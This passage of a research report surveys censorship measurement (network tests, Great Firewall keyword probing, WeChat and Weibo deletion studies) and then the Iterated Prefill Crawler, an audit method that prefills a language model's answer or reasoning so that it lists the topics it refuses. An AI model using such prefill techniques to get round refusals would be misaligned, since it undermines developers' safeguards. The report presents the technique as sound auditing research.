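Some sites also turn testers away. GoDaddy, a hosting company, mistook Censored Planet's requests for an attack and returned an "Access Denied" page. Other sites refuse visitors from whole countries. Sundara Raman and colleagues looked up 75 American government and military domains and got correct addresses in 98.35% of tests from the United States but only 36.06% of tests from China. In 19.06% of the Chinese tests, the lookup returned an error that earlier research had traced to American servers refusing Chinese resolvers. A tester could wrongly attribute these errors to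 Chinese censorship.

Faults in the testing software can also make a service look blocked. When the messaging app Signal changed a security certificate, older versions of OONI Probe reported Signal's valid certificates as invalid. OONI's scoring treats this as strong evidence of blocking, and the control cannot catch the error because the fault is in OONI Probe. OONI therefore recommends checking which tests fail. Failures on many unrelated networks suggest a bug if they occur only in old versions of OONI Probe. If every version fails on just one network, that suggests the network is the cause.

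Fingerprints help to sort the remaining cases. Between January and September 2022, about 31 million of Censored Planet's HTTP tests returned a different page or response from the one expected. About 54% matched a known innocent page, such as a notice to automated visitors, and only 2.4% matched a known block page. The other 44% matched neither. Fingerprints can help rule out or confirm blocking in many cases, but someone has to collect them by hand, and a new block page won't match any of them at first.

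Tests from a second vantage point can also distinguish a network's filter from a local problem. Riedler and colleagues retested sites that had produced anomalies in OONI's data through servers on the same networks. If both tests failed, the volunteer's equipment was unlikely to be the cause. After they combined these results with DNS tests and known block pages, Iran, Russia and China had the most blocked sites, and France fell to 13th. The United States stayed in the top ten, which they take as a sign that false positives remain.

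Remote tests have limitations too. Of the 32,217 resolvers that Riedler and colleagues tried to reach, only 1,112 responded, because providers often serve only their own customers. Some servers in Kyrgyzstan also appeared to block 3,695 sites with Russia's national block page, probably because their traffic passed through Russia. A researcher who looked only at the servers' location would have wrongly attributed the blocking to Kyrgyzstan.

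The number of tests can also exaggerate the evidence, because forty-two anomalies may all come from one volunteer and anyone can submit false results. OONI's newer system therefore gives each installation of the app a pseudonymous identity, so that researchers can count how many separate installations report the same result.

### The list of sites to test

Both projects choose most of their sites from global and country-specific lists maintained by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. A routine test will not find a blocked site that is missing from these lists. Volunteers can add other sites, and OONI's data for the six months that Riedler and colleagues studied covered 136,016 domains, far more than Censored Planet's 2,000. But a volunteer has to suspect that a site is blocked before testing it.

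OONI's automatic alerts cover even less. According to its *User guide*, they cover mainly social media and messaging sites, so they cannot detect the blocking of a country's local news sites. Their list also included Twitter's old domain name, so they may not have monitored its current one, x.com.

Official blocklists can fill some of the gaps. Riedler and colleagues found 40 such lists, many covering gambling sites. Russia lets people check one domain at a time but does not publish its full list. A hidden list of forbidden words is even harder to recover, because researchers must guess the words as well as test them.

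### Risk to volunteers and server owners

A volunteer who runs OONI Probe contacts forbidden sites from their own connection. OONI warns that the app is not a privacy tool and that a government, internet provider or employer may be able to see that someone is using it. The danger is often greatest during protests, when the data is most useful. Volunteers must pass a quiz about the risks before they can run tests, and OONI publishes the network they used rather than their exact location.

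More detailed data can increase the risk. On 10 November 2026, OONI announced an experiment to locate filtering equipment on a network. The experiment's advanced mode could let others estimate which city a volunteer is in, according to *The TLS Middlebox experiment in OONI Probe* (2026). OONI offers that mode only in the command-line version of the app, to people who opt in, and is surveying users on whether they would let it collect more geographic and network data.

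Censored Planet needs no volunteers, but it sends requests for forbidden sites to machines whose owners have not agreed to take part. To avoid exposing private individuals, it favours servers that probably belong to organisations. In a 2020 presentation, it described choosing web servers with a type of security certificate that organisations are more likely to hold. It regularly used about 30,000 of the more than 50 million web servers worldwide.

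## ConceptDoppler, WeChat and Weibo: finding hidden keyword lists and deleted posts

OONI and Censored Planet start from lists of websites to test, but a filter that searches messages for forbidden words could react to any word or phrase in the language.

### Testing words on the Great Firewall

In 2007, routers in the Great Firewall, China's national web filter, searched unencrypted web requests for forbidden words. When a router found one, it broke the connection by sending forged reset messages to both computers. These messages also reached senders outside China, so a person abroad could test whether a word was forbidden.

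Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007), in *ConceptDoppler*, used these resets to recover part of the list. They sent requests containing one term each to a search site in China and recorded which terms caused a reset. On one route they studied, the firewall blocked communication between the two computers for 90 seconds after a reset, so the researchers waited 100 seconds before trying the next term. If there was no reset, they waited five seconds.

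A missing reset did not prove that a term was allowed. The researchers repeatedly sent "FALUN" for three days, knowing that the firewall blocked the word because it refers to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. At some times of day, more than a quarter of these requests got through. Of 296 Chinese servers they tried, 84 never produced a reset, apparently because no filtering router lay on the path. Misconfigured equipment can also send resets, and the researchers removed 56 false positives by hand from their list of blocked terms.

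Testing was also slow. The researchers had 942,033 candidate terms from the Chinese Wikipedia. At five seconds each, a single pass would take about 55 days, during which the censors could change the list. It would also put a heavy load on other people's servers. The researchers therefore needed a way to decide which terms to test first, as does anyone who crawls a chatbot for refused topics.

### Ranking the untested terms

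Crandall and colleagues ranked terms with latent semantic analysis, which estimates how closely two terms are related by comparing the documents in which each appears. Suppose a researcher knows that censors have banned "Orvel dam" and wants to find related banned terms. The researcher counts how often five terms appear in each of three short articles.

| Term | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
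|---|---|---|---|
| Orvel dam | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ministry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| inquiry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| folk festival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| accordion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method first weights the counts so that common terms matter less. The weight of a term in an article is

(share of the article's terms) × log(number of articles / number that contain the term)

The example leaves out this step because it would not change the ranking here.

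Comparing the rows directly would not help the researcher much. "Orvel dam" and "inquiry" never appear in the same article, so their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for "Orvel dam" and "folk festival". But "Orvel dam" and "inquiry" each appear in articles with "ministry", which suggests a connection.

To use such indirect connections, the method splits the table X into patterns, ordered by strength:

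X = UΣVᵀ

The diagonal of Σ holds the strengths, which here are about 1.73, 1.41 and 1. The strongest pattern combines articles 1 and 2, the next is article 3 alone, and the weakest is the difference between articles 1 and 2. The researcher keeps the two strongest patterns and discards the weakest as noise. Each term now has a position along the two remaining patterns:

- Orvel dam: (0.71, 0)
- ministry: (1.41, 0)
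- inquiry: (0.71, 0)
- folk festival: (0, 1)
- accordion: (0, 1)

The similarity between "Orvel dam" and "inquiry" has risen from 0 to 1, because only the discarded pattern separated them. "Folk festival" still scores 0. The researcher would therefore test "ministry" and "inquiry" first. With real articles, most scores fall between 0 and 1.

Crandall and colleagues applied this to 94,863 Wikipedia articles and kept 600 patterns. They chose 12 starting ideas, some known to be sensitive and others more speculative, and tested the 2,500 terms closest to each, along with 2,500 random terms as a control. The 13 lists had 32,500 entries in total, though some terms appeared on more than one list. They found 122 blocked terms.

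| Starting idea | Blocked terms among the 2,500 tested |
|---|---|
| Epoch Times (a newspaper linked to Falun Gong) | 37 |
| Red Terror | 32 |
| Gao Zhisheng (a human rights lawyer) | 21 |
| Zhao Ziyang (a party leader removed in 1989) | 20 |
| June 4th events (the Tiananmen protests) | 14 |
| Election | 9 |
| East Turkistan (a name for Xinjiang) | 8 |
| World War II | 7 |
| Germany | 6 |
| Taiwan | 3 |
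| Tsunami | 3 |
| Li Hongzhi (founder of Falun Gong) | 0 |
| Random terms | 4 |

The best list had about nine times as many blocked terms as the random one, but three lists had fewer than the random one. The list for Li Hongzhi had no blocked terms, although Falun Gong was among the firewall's main targets. A good starting idea therefore has to be politically sensitive and also close to other banned terms in the chosen documents.

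Some of the success may also come from a single article. On the list for Zhao Ziyang, the seven terms ranked 1,372 to 1,378 were all blocked. They include Falun Dafa, dissident newspapers such as the Epoch Times, and the Tibetan independence movement. Terms that appear only in the same article get identical scores, so one Wikipedia page, perhaps about censorship itself, could have supplied all seven.

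A reset also does not show which part of a term caused it. The firewall blocked the Chinese name of the German state Nordrhein-Westfalen, and the researchers found that the last two characters, pronounced "falen", were enough to trigger a reset. The censors had probably banned them because people used similar-sounding characters to write about Falun Gong. Without testing parts of the name, an auditor might have concluded that China was censoring news about Germany.

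### Lists inside apps and lists on servers

Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) describes how some Chinese chat apps check each message against a keyword list stored on the user's phone or computer before sending it. Researchers can take such an app apart and extract the list instead of guessing what is on it. They have done this with TOM-Skype, the version of Skype offered in China until 2013, and with several live-streaming apps. This gives them a full record of the words that the app blocked over a given period.

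WeChat, China's most popular chat app, checks messages on its servers, so the app contains no keyword list to extract. Researchers have to use sample testing, in which they send suspected words from one account to another and see which arrive. This can find only blocked words that are in the sample.

Citizen Lab tested WeChat with 26,821 keywords from lists it had extracted from other apps. In June 2016, it sent them in one-to-one chats between accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. WeChat blocked only the name Falun Gong, in simplified and traditional characters, and the researchers could not reproduce that result in August. In group chats, where a message can reach up to 500 people, they found 174 blocked entries in July. More than half concerned the Tiananmen protests. Only one was pornographic, although the sample included thousands of terms about sex, drugs, weapons and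 gambling. The lists from other apps were therefore useful for choosing what to test, though they poorly predicted what WeChat would block.

The restriction applied to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, even when their owners were abroad or later linked a foreign number. A Chinese student in Canada could therefore be blocked from sending a group message that a Canadian classmate in the same group could send freely.

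In 2013, WeChat told users when it could not send a message because of "local laws, regulations, and policies". By June 2016 it had stopped giving this notice. A blocked message appeared as usual on the sender's screen but never reached the recipient, and the two could discover the block only by comparing their chat logs. This is covert in the sense used in this report, and the sender may assume that the other person has chosen not to reply.

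WeChat's keyword list changes with the news. In August 2016, WeChat blocked a combination of terms about a strike in the city of Lianyungang, where residents were protesting against a possible nuclear plant, but by November it no longer did. In September 2016, it began blocking a phrase from a speech in which Xi Jinping misread "be lenient to farmers" as "loosen clothing". Researchers who tested only once would have missed one of these blocks.

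In early 2020, WeChat also blocked messages about the coronavirus. BuzzFeed News' *China's Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January* reported that Citizen Lab had found 516 blocked keyword combinations between 1 January and 15 February. A Citizen Lab researcher said in the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* that some blocks lasted only a few days and others lasted months.

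These tests show what WeChat blocks, but the researchers could not tell whether the company was following government orders or blocking more than was required so that it would avoid a reprimand. Citizen Lab's *Managing the Message*, a study of the 2017 party congress, gives such over-blocking as a possible reason WeChat blocked references to the party's own policies. Blocking those references may have stopped harmless and even supportive messages.

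### Halving a blocked message

Sending 26,821 keywords one at a time would be slow, so Citizen Lab pasted a few hundred into each message. If a message got through, all the words in it were allowed. If WeChat blocked it, the researchers sent half of the words, then half of the blocked half, and so on until they found the cause. With one banned word among 256, this takes eight more messages, because halving 256 eight times leaves 1.

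The method fails when the filter reacts to a combination of terms. WeChat blocked messages that contained "six four" (4 June), "student" and "democracy movement", but delivered each term when the researchers sent it alone. The three terms could appear anywhere in the message, so WeChat also blocked a message whose sender said they were a student, had a birthday on 4 June and were reading a book about democracy movements.

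Suppose that a filter blocks any message containing both "Orvel" and "inquiry", and a researcher sends these eight words:

rain, Orvel, river, engineers, school, inquiry, train, harvest

The filter blocks the message but delivers its first four words and its last four when each is sent separately, because each half contains only part of the combination. The researcher can instead look for the shortest opening section that the filter blocks. It delivers the first four words, blocks the first six and delivers the first five, so the sixth word, "inquiry", must be part of the combination.

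The researcher now keeps "inquiry" in every message and searches the words before it. The filter blocks "inquiry, rain, Orvel" but delivers "inquiry, rain", so "Orvel" is also needed to trigger the block. A final message containing only "inquiry" and "Orvel" is blocked too, which confirms that no third word is involved. This takes six messages after the original one. A longer combination needs another search for each extra part.

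Real messages are harder to analyse. A message may contain two banned combinations, so removing part of one does not unblock it. Some rules require an exact phrase. WeChat blocked "June 4 Memorial" but delivered a sentence that separated the date from the word "memorial". Chinese is written without spaces, so cutting a text in the wrong place can split a banned phrase and make it look harmless.

Citizen Lab wrote a script that divided the sample into groups of up to 100 keywords. The script ended a group early if the next word would complete a rule the researchers already knew, so any group that WeChat blocked had to contain an undiscovered rule.

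Of the 174 entries they found, 95 were single words or phrases and 79 were combinations. A test that sent each keyword separately, as ConceptDoppler did, would have missed the combinations, about 45% of the total. Researchers can also start from a text instead of a word list. Xiong and Knockel describe earlier studies that sent whole news articles over the platform and, when it filtered one, sent further messages to isolate the combination responsible. An article is more likely than a shuffled word list to contain terms that censors would ban together, but researchers still have to pick articles on the right subject.

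### Which posts censors delete

Keyword filters stop a message before anyone reads it. On social media, censors also delete posts after publication, so researchers can save a post's text and later check whether the post is still there.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tracked deletions on 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. They used keywords to collect 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and randomly selected 127,283 for further analysis. Their software saved posts soon after they appeared, then repeatedly checked whether they were still online. Many sites replaced a deleted post with a notice, which helped the researchers distinguish deletion from a technical fault.

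About 13% of all posts disappeared, mostly within a day. Topic sensitivity made less difference than the researchers had expected. Censors removed 24% of posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% on moderately sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive.

The researchers compared two explanations. Under the "state critique" theory, censors remove criticism of the government. Under the "collective action potential" theory, they remove posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whether the posts support or criticise the government. Such events include protests and new activity by people who have organised protests before.

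To test these theories, they found 87 sudden increases in the number of posts on a topic and identified the event behind each one. They then measured

censorship magnitude = (% deleted during the increase) − (% deleted at other times)

If censors normally delete 5% of posts on a topic but delete 60% during a protest, the magnitude is 55 percentage points. The average was 27 points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Censorship of pornography and criticism of the censors was always high.

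During protests and similar events, censors removed about 80% of both critical and supportive posts. They deleted one post that praised official policy on demolishing homes and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation sent crowds to the shops, and censors deleted posts about that too. They removed about 10% of posts about policies and news, again with little difference between criticism and support. Scathing attacks on the one-child policy and on a city government stayed online.

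The censorship therefore went beyond calls to protest. A post could be removed for mentioning a protest, even if its author opposed it.

### A randomised posting experiment

The 2013 study could not include posts that websites had stopped before publication. It also could not rule out other differences between posts about protests and posts about policy, such as their authors or wording. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, dealt with both problems by writing the posts themselves.

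The researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including Sina Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter. In each of three rounds between April and July 2013, they submitted two posts from each account, 1,200 in total. One post in each pair was about an event with collective action potential or a borderline case, and the other was about a policy or news story. One supported the government and the other criticised it. They randomised which post was critical, the order of the posts and the specific events. The posts were 100 to 200 characters long, and the same assistants wrote all the types.

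Posts about the four collective action events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. The four included a protest over farmland in the village of Panxu and the release of an album by Ai Weiwei. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference. The estimated effect was slightly above zero for six of the 12 events and slightly below zero for the other six.

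The estimates for single events are imprecise because each collective action event had only about 100 posts, roughly 50 on each side. If censors removed about half of the posts, the margin of error for the difference between the two sides would be around 20 percentage points. A moderate bias against criticism of one event could easily go undetected, though a large bias across all 12 events would have been hard to miss.

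The researchers also found censorship that the earlier method had missed because it relied on published posts. Automatic systems on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of all the researchers' posts, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of the total was blocked before publication. Users usually got a message that a post was under review, so this was less covert than WeChat's filtering.

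The automatic review did a poor job of sorting posts by content. It held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones, probably because both used the same political words. Human censors then decided what to publish, and they accounted for almost all of the preference for removing posts about collective action. An auditor who recovered the keyword list would have learned which posts were held, but not which ones the censors wanted to remove.

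To see the censors' tools, the researchers set up their own social media site in China, which only they could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to keep it within the rules. The software could hold posts based on keywords, internet address, forum or the user's history, and each site's owner chose the settings. This helps explain why researchers who tested different sites had recovered conflicting word lists. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

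### How far the finding extends

The main challenge, from Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, is that many posts in the 2013 data appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on policy proposals. Censors had an obvious reason to leave criticism in those posts alone. Mixing it with unsolicited criticism would make the government look more tolerant than it was. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship orders, Gueorguiev and Malesky support a more conservative version of the original conclusion.

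Random assignment does not fully answer this objection. It makes supportive and critical posts about the same event comparable, but the researchers still chose the events. If officials wanted comments on a proposed tax, for example, an experiment about that tax would find little censorship of critics.

*Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the collective action theory is strong but argues that the theory cannot explain every decision. The theory leaves out who wrote the post. *Selective Censorship on Rightists and Leftists* followed Sina Weibo for a month and found that censors treated the two groups differently. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) studied which users social media companies report to the government, rather than which posts are deleted, and found that content mattered less than commonly thought. The 2014 experiment used accounts created for the purpose,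 so it could not show how censors would treat the same words from someone with a large following.

WeChat's list is also hard to reconcile with the claim that censors tolerate criticism of leaders. It included insulting nicknames for Xi Jinping, and WeChat blocked the phrase he misread even in one-to-one chats, where there was no crowd to organise. The two sets of results come from different years and kinds of service, and WeChat was filtering by keyword, which King and colleagues found to be inaccurate. Results from one platform are a poor guide to what another will suppress.

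### Search results from approved sources

For some queries, search platforms in China return results only from approved sources, such as government websites and state media. This is soft suppression, because it hides other material without deleting it and the user sees what looks like an ordinary page of results.

In *Missing Links* (2023), Jeffrey Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks of Citizen Lab compared eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Microsoft's Bing and the search functions of Weibo and the video app Douyin. They found more than 60,000 rules that removed all results or restricted which ones users could see. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches. Counting rules is therefore a poor way to compare censors, since one rule against "Orvel" blocks far more searches than a hundred rules against longer phrases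 that contain it.

To detect this kind of restriction, an auditor has to look at where the results come from. Suppose a search for the Orvel dam returns 50 pages from only four websites, all run by the government or state media, while a search for a similar dam returns pages from 30 websites, including foreign newspapers and engineering journals. The difference suggests a list of approved sources, but it could also mean that few others have written about Orvel. A better test starts with an independent article that mentions Orvel and that the search engine normally finds. The auditor adds "Orvel" to the query that finds it. If the article disappears, a lack of coverage can't be the reason.

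## The Iterated Prefill Crawler: listing the topics a model refuses

An auditor can get candidate topics from the language model itself, whereas ConceptDoppler needed an encyclopedia to supply words that a filter might block. Rager and colleagues introduced refusal discovery, the problem of finding, without a prepared list, every topic a model refuses to discuss. Most audits test only for failures that somebody already expects. The Iterated Prefill Crawler, published in May 2025, instead makes a model name topics it avoids, checks whether it refuses them, and uses each refused topic to find others.

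### Making a model name its forbidden topics

A model asked directly for its forbidden topics may decline or state a general policy. The crawler gets around this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer or reasoning and letting the model continue. These words read as though the model had already agreed to list the topics it avoids, so the most likely continuation is the list. Prefilling also takes up the first few words, where refusals usually begin.

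Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* showed that prefilled words could get DeepSeek-R1 to discuss Tiananmen. This led the research group to ask what else the model had information about but would not discuss, and the crawler grew out of that question.

The position of the planted words affects which subjects are uncovered. Rager and colleagues compared five positions on a model from the AI search company Perplexity. Planting words at the start of the model's reasoning uncovered 16 of 17 subjects. Three of the other four positions uncovered the missing one, Chinese historical events, so an auditor would do better to try several.

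Prefilling also works like a leading question. If the prefilled text introduces a list, the model will produce one, whether or not the items are true. The crawler therefore treats each item as a hypothesis to test.

### The crawling cycle

The crawl starts from the generic phrase "a sensitive topic". The model's prefilled answer contains a list of terms, and the crawler keeps the first ten because longer lists tend to be repetitive.

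The crawler then removes duplicates by translating Chinese terms into English, converting each term into an embedding that represents its meaning, and discarding terms that are too similar to ones it already has. Rager and colleagues used 154 hand-labelled pairs of terms to choose the similarity cut-off, but found that no single value worked well. Two unrelated phrases that are equally abstract can score as more similar than a general topic and a specific example of it. With a badly chosen cut-off, the crawler could discard a narrow topic before testing it.

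For each remaining term, the model writes six requests for help with that topic. The crawler sends these back to the model without prefilling. If the model refuses to write or answer at least three of the six, the crawler counts the term as refused and adds it to a pool. The next round starts from a random term in the pool.

Suppose a model refuses to discuss the Orvel dam. The first list might include "criticism of the government", and the model might refuse four of the six requests on that subject. A later round starting from that term might produce "failures of public works", and a round starting from that one might produce "the Orvel collapse", so the auditor could find the topic without having heard of Orvel.

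Six requests give only a rough measure. If a model refuses a share p of all requests on a topic, and the refusals are independent, the chance that the crawler lists the topic is

P(listed) = Σ C(6, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 3 to 6

Here C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of six. A topic the model refuses 10% of the time has a 1.6% chance of being listed, and one it refuses 30% of the time has a 26% chance. If the model refuses a topic 60% of the time, the crawler has an 18% chance of missing it. An auditor who wants to publish the list should retest each entry with more questions.

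The wording of the requests also affects which refusals are found. Rager and colleagues first inserted each term into a fixed question asking for the model's opinion. These questions caught refusals on subjects such as fraud, but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as an incomplete question. Letting the model write a realistic request for each term solved this problem.

At the end of the crawl, a language model groups the refused terms into topics. The model under test also ranks them by repeatedly choosing the more forbidden of two terms. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a win against a highly rated opponent earns more points. The ranking shows which topics the model describes as most sensitive, and these may not be the ones it refuses most often.

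### A test with a known answer

To measure how much the crawler finds, Rager and colleagues needed a model whose forbidden topics were public. They chose Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety data covers 36 topics. They allowed the crawler 1,000 prompts and compared its results with those from asking the model directly, in various ways, what it would not do.

| Kind of request | Topics in the training data | Found by the crawler | Found by asking |
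|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, misuse, misinformation, privacy and other safety topics | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete or confused requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 28 |

The paper reports a recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83 for the crawler and 0.77 for asking. Its abstract says the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics, but the results by category add up to 30. The lower number is probably right, because 30 out of 36 is 0.83 and the paper names six topics that both methods missed.

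Those six were expressions of curiosity, requests for recommendations, accounts of a challenge, descriptions of a dream, unanswerable questions, and limits on style and length. All six are kinds of request rather than subjects, and a model may have no obvious name for them. The crawler's two extra finds were subjective questions and requests for output in a form the model could not produce.

Asking also needed fewer prompts to reach its result. If each of the six requests takes one prompt to write and another to send, testing a term takes 12 prompts, and a limit of 1,000 prompts covers only about 80 terms.

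This benchmark is a poor test for covert suppression. Both methods found all 16 safety topics, but topics like violence and fraud are obvious guesses for what almost any chatbot should avoid. A harder test would be to train a model to refuse one obscure subject, such as Orvel, and check whether the crawler finds it. The benchmark also measures only recall, so it does not show how many topics the crawler lists by mistake.

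### What the crawls found

Rager and colleagues then crawled four models whose safety data is not public: Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Perplexity's R1-1776. Claude Haiku 3.5 did not normally write out its reasoning, so they instructed it to do so and prefilled the start.

All four models refused requests about human trafficking, fraud, harassment and other plainly harmful subjects. They differed most on politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused all 12 groups of topics that the researchers classified as sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and censorship. Llama and Claude answered requests about nearly all of them. DeepSeek built its 70B model by training Llama further, so its refusals on these topics probably came from that training.

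DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused to discuss some subjects that the other three would, such as drug use, academic dishonesty and environmental destruction, so a high number of refusals does not by itself indicate political censorship.

Asking DeepSeek-R1 directly revealed many of its refusals about illegal activities but almost none about Chinese politics. This is the best evidence that prefilling helps. On Tulu, it had added only two topics to those found by asking directly. Nobody outside DeepSeek has a complete list of the model's forbidden topics, so the share the crawler found is unknown.

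The raw lists need a lot of cleaning. DeepSeek's includes "None", fragments of sentences and one of the model's stock refusals. Many of the useful entries are broad, such as "national leaders" and "sensitive historical events", though a few are as specific as the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An auditor whose crawl stopped at "sensitive historical events" would not learn that Orvel was one of them. Rager and colleagues suggest that an auditor could focus the search by choosing the starting terms, but the auditor would need some idea of where to look.

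Some entries resemble official rules. For example, DeepSeek's list includes content that could damage China's national image, a risk also listed in the Chinese standard for AI services. The model may have learned such phrases from refusal training or from ordinary texts about Chinese law. The six requests can show that the model refuses a topic, but they can't show where it learned to refuse it.

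### Censorship that returned after compression

Perplexity made R1-1776 by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original model censored. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages. Rager and colleagues crawled a smaller version, based on Llama 70B, that Perplexity released later.

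Perplexity tested that version on more than 1,000 examples. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, its page accompanying the weights, lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 before retraining and 0.2 after. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

The published weights are in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Operators often quantize weights, compressing them to 8 bits to save memory and money. Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit version refused 10 of the 12 groups of China-related topics, while the bf16 version refused none of those 10. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the bf16 version described the protests, while the 8-bit version produced the empty reasoning typical of thought suppression, then apologised and declined to answer.

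A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been serving users the 8-bit model, which was considerably more censored than the one the company had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues do not establish why compression brought the refusals back, but rounding offers a plausible explanation. A simple 8-bit scheme replaces each weight w with

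q(w) = s × round(w / s)

where s is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can store. Suppose s is 0.01 and retraining raised one weight from 0.412 to 0.414. Both round to 0.41, so the change disappears. If retraining raised another weight from 0.414 to 0.416, the first value rounds to 0.41 and the second to 0.42, which makes the change five times as large. Rounding therefore distorts small edits across the whole network. Retraining that only just outweighed the old refusals might not survive this, even if the model's score in mathematics did.

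The case supports testing the deployed version more than it supports crawling. Perplexity's list of 300 subjects very likely included Tiananmen and Taiwan, so its own test would probably have exposed the problem if the company had run it on the 8-bit model. The crawler's advantage would be finding subjects missing from the list.

An audit's findings for one version of a model may also not hold for untested versions. Perplexity's page for the model links to 18 compressed versions. Retraining can remove censorship as well as restore it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that models distilled from Chinese ones do not always keep their restrictions. A public service may also add a filter. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, several Qwen models returned too many errors through their API to be usable, which Frank considers consistent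 with extra filtering at the API. An auditor should therefore record the exact weights, compression and service tested, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### What the crawler can miss

The crawler finds only topics that the model can name. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that a model might consistently refuse a topic without having learned to describe it as forbidden. For example, someone could train a model on refusals about Orvel without including any statement that Orvel was off limits.

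Models can predict their own refusals to some extent. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed four models 300 requests on subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, along with paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. On requests that a model refused sometimes but not usually, accuracy fell to between 56% and 78%.

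The crawler has to check each term because a model can mispredict its own refusals. Llama predicted refusals far more often than it refused, and on requests that it nearly always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time. The experiment was also easier than crawling in one respect, because the models only had to judge requests they were given. Recognising a question about Orvel is easier than naming Orvel unprompted. None of the requests concerned political censorship.

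A restriction outside the model is harder for the crawler to find. If a separate filter blocks questions about Orvel, the model has no access to the filter's list, so the list doesn't make the model more likely to name Orvel. The crawler might still come across the word by chance and record the block if it sends its test questions through the public service, but its results would not show whether the filter or the model had refused. Rager and colleagues note that even with open weights, the crawler cannot distinguish a deliberately trained refusal from one that the model learned by accident.

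The crawler's most serious gap is that it misses soft suppression. If a model blames the Orvel collapse on rain, it has answered the question, so the crawler would drop the topic and never use it to find related ones. The Qwen3.5 models that gave slanted answers to all of Frank's questions would have produced few or no entries on Chinese politics. The China Media Project found soft suppression in R1-1776 when it tested Perplexity's free version. In English, the model treated most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original, but in Chinese it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and praised the government's record in Xinjiang, which a count of refusals would have missed.

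An auditor could replace the crawler's refusal test with a broader one, such as the judge model used by García-Ferrero and colleagues, whose twelve categories of refusal include soft suppression. This would catch more suppression, but it would also introduce the judge's errors, and one wrong verdict can lead later rounds of the crawl to explore an irrelevant subject.

Developers can also train models to resist the technique. Rager and colleagues cite a defence in which a model learns to abandon an unsafe answer partway through and start again. This is meant to stop people from extracting dangerous instructions, but it could also stop an auditor from extracting a list of forbidden topics. The researchers decided that publishing the method was worth the risk, partly because prefilling was already well known.

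### Who still allows prefilling

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can prefill its answers, because they control the text that the model continues. The provider of a commercial service decides whether users can do this. When Rager and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic's API allowed prefilling, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to control an answer's format or keep Claude in character. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that prefilling either model returns an error.

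Anthropic also encrypts the reasoning of its recent models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, users can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation and send it back with the reasoning that followed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. The rule does not concern prefilling, but it removes another way outsiders might have studied how the model reasons about a restricted topic.

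DeepSeek still allows prefilling, so outsiders can use the crawler on its models, but not on Anthropic's latest models. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes how to supply the start of an answer, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* says that users can also supply reasoning, which was the most productive of the five positions compared. Huawei Cloud offers prefilling for DeepSeek-V3.2, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* also lists Mistral among the providers that support it.

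Later work on censored models has concentrated on getting truthful answers out of them, which helps once an auditor knows which topics to ask about. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, from March 2026, compares methods for doing this.

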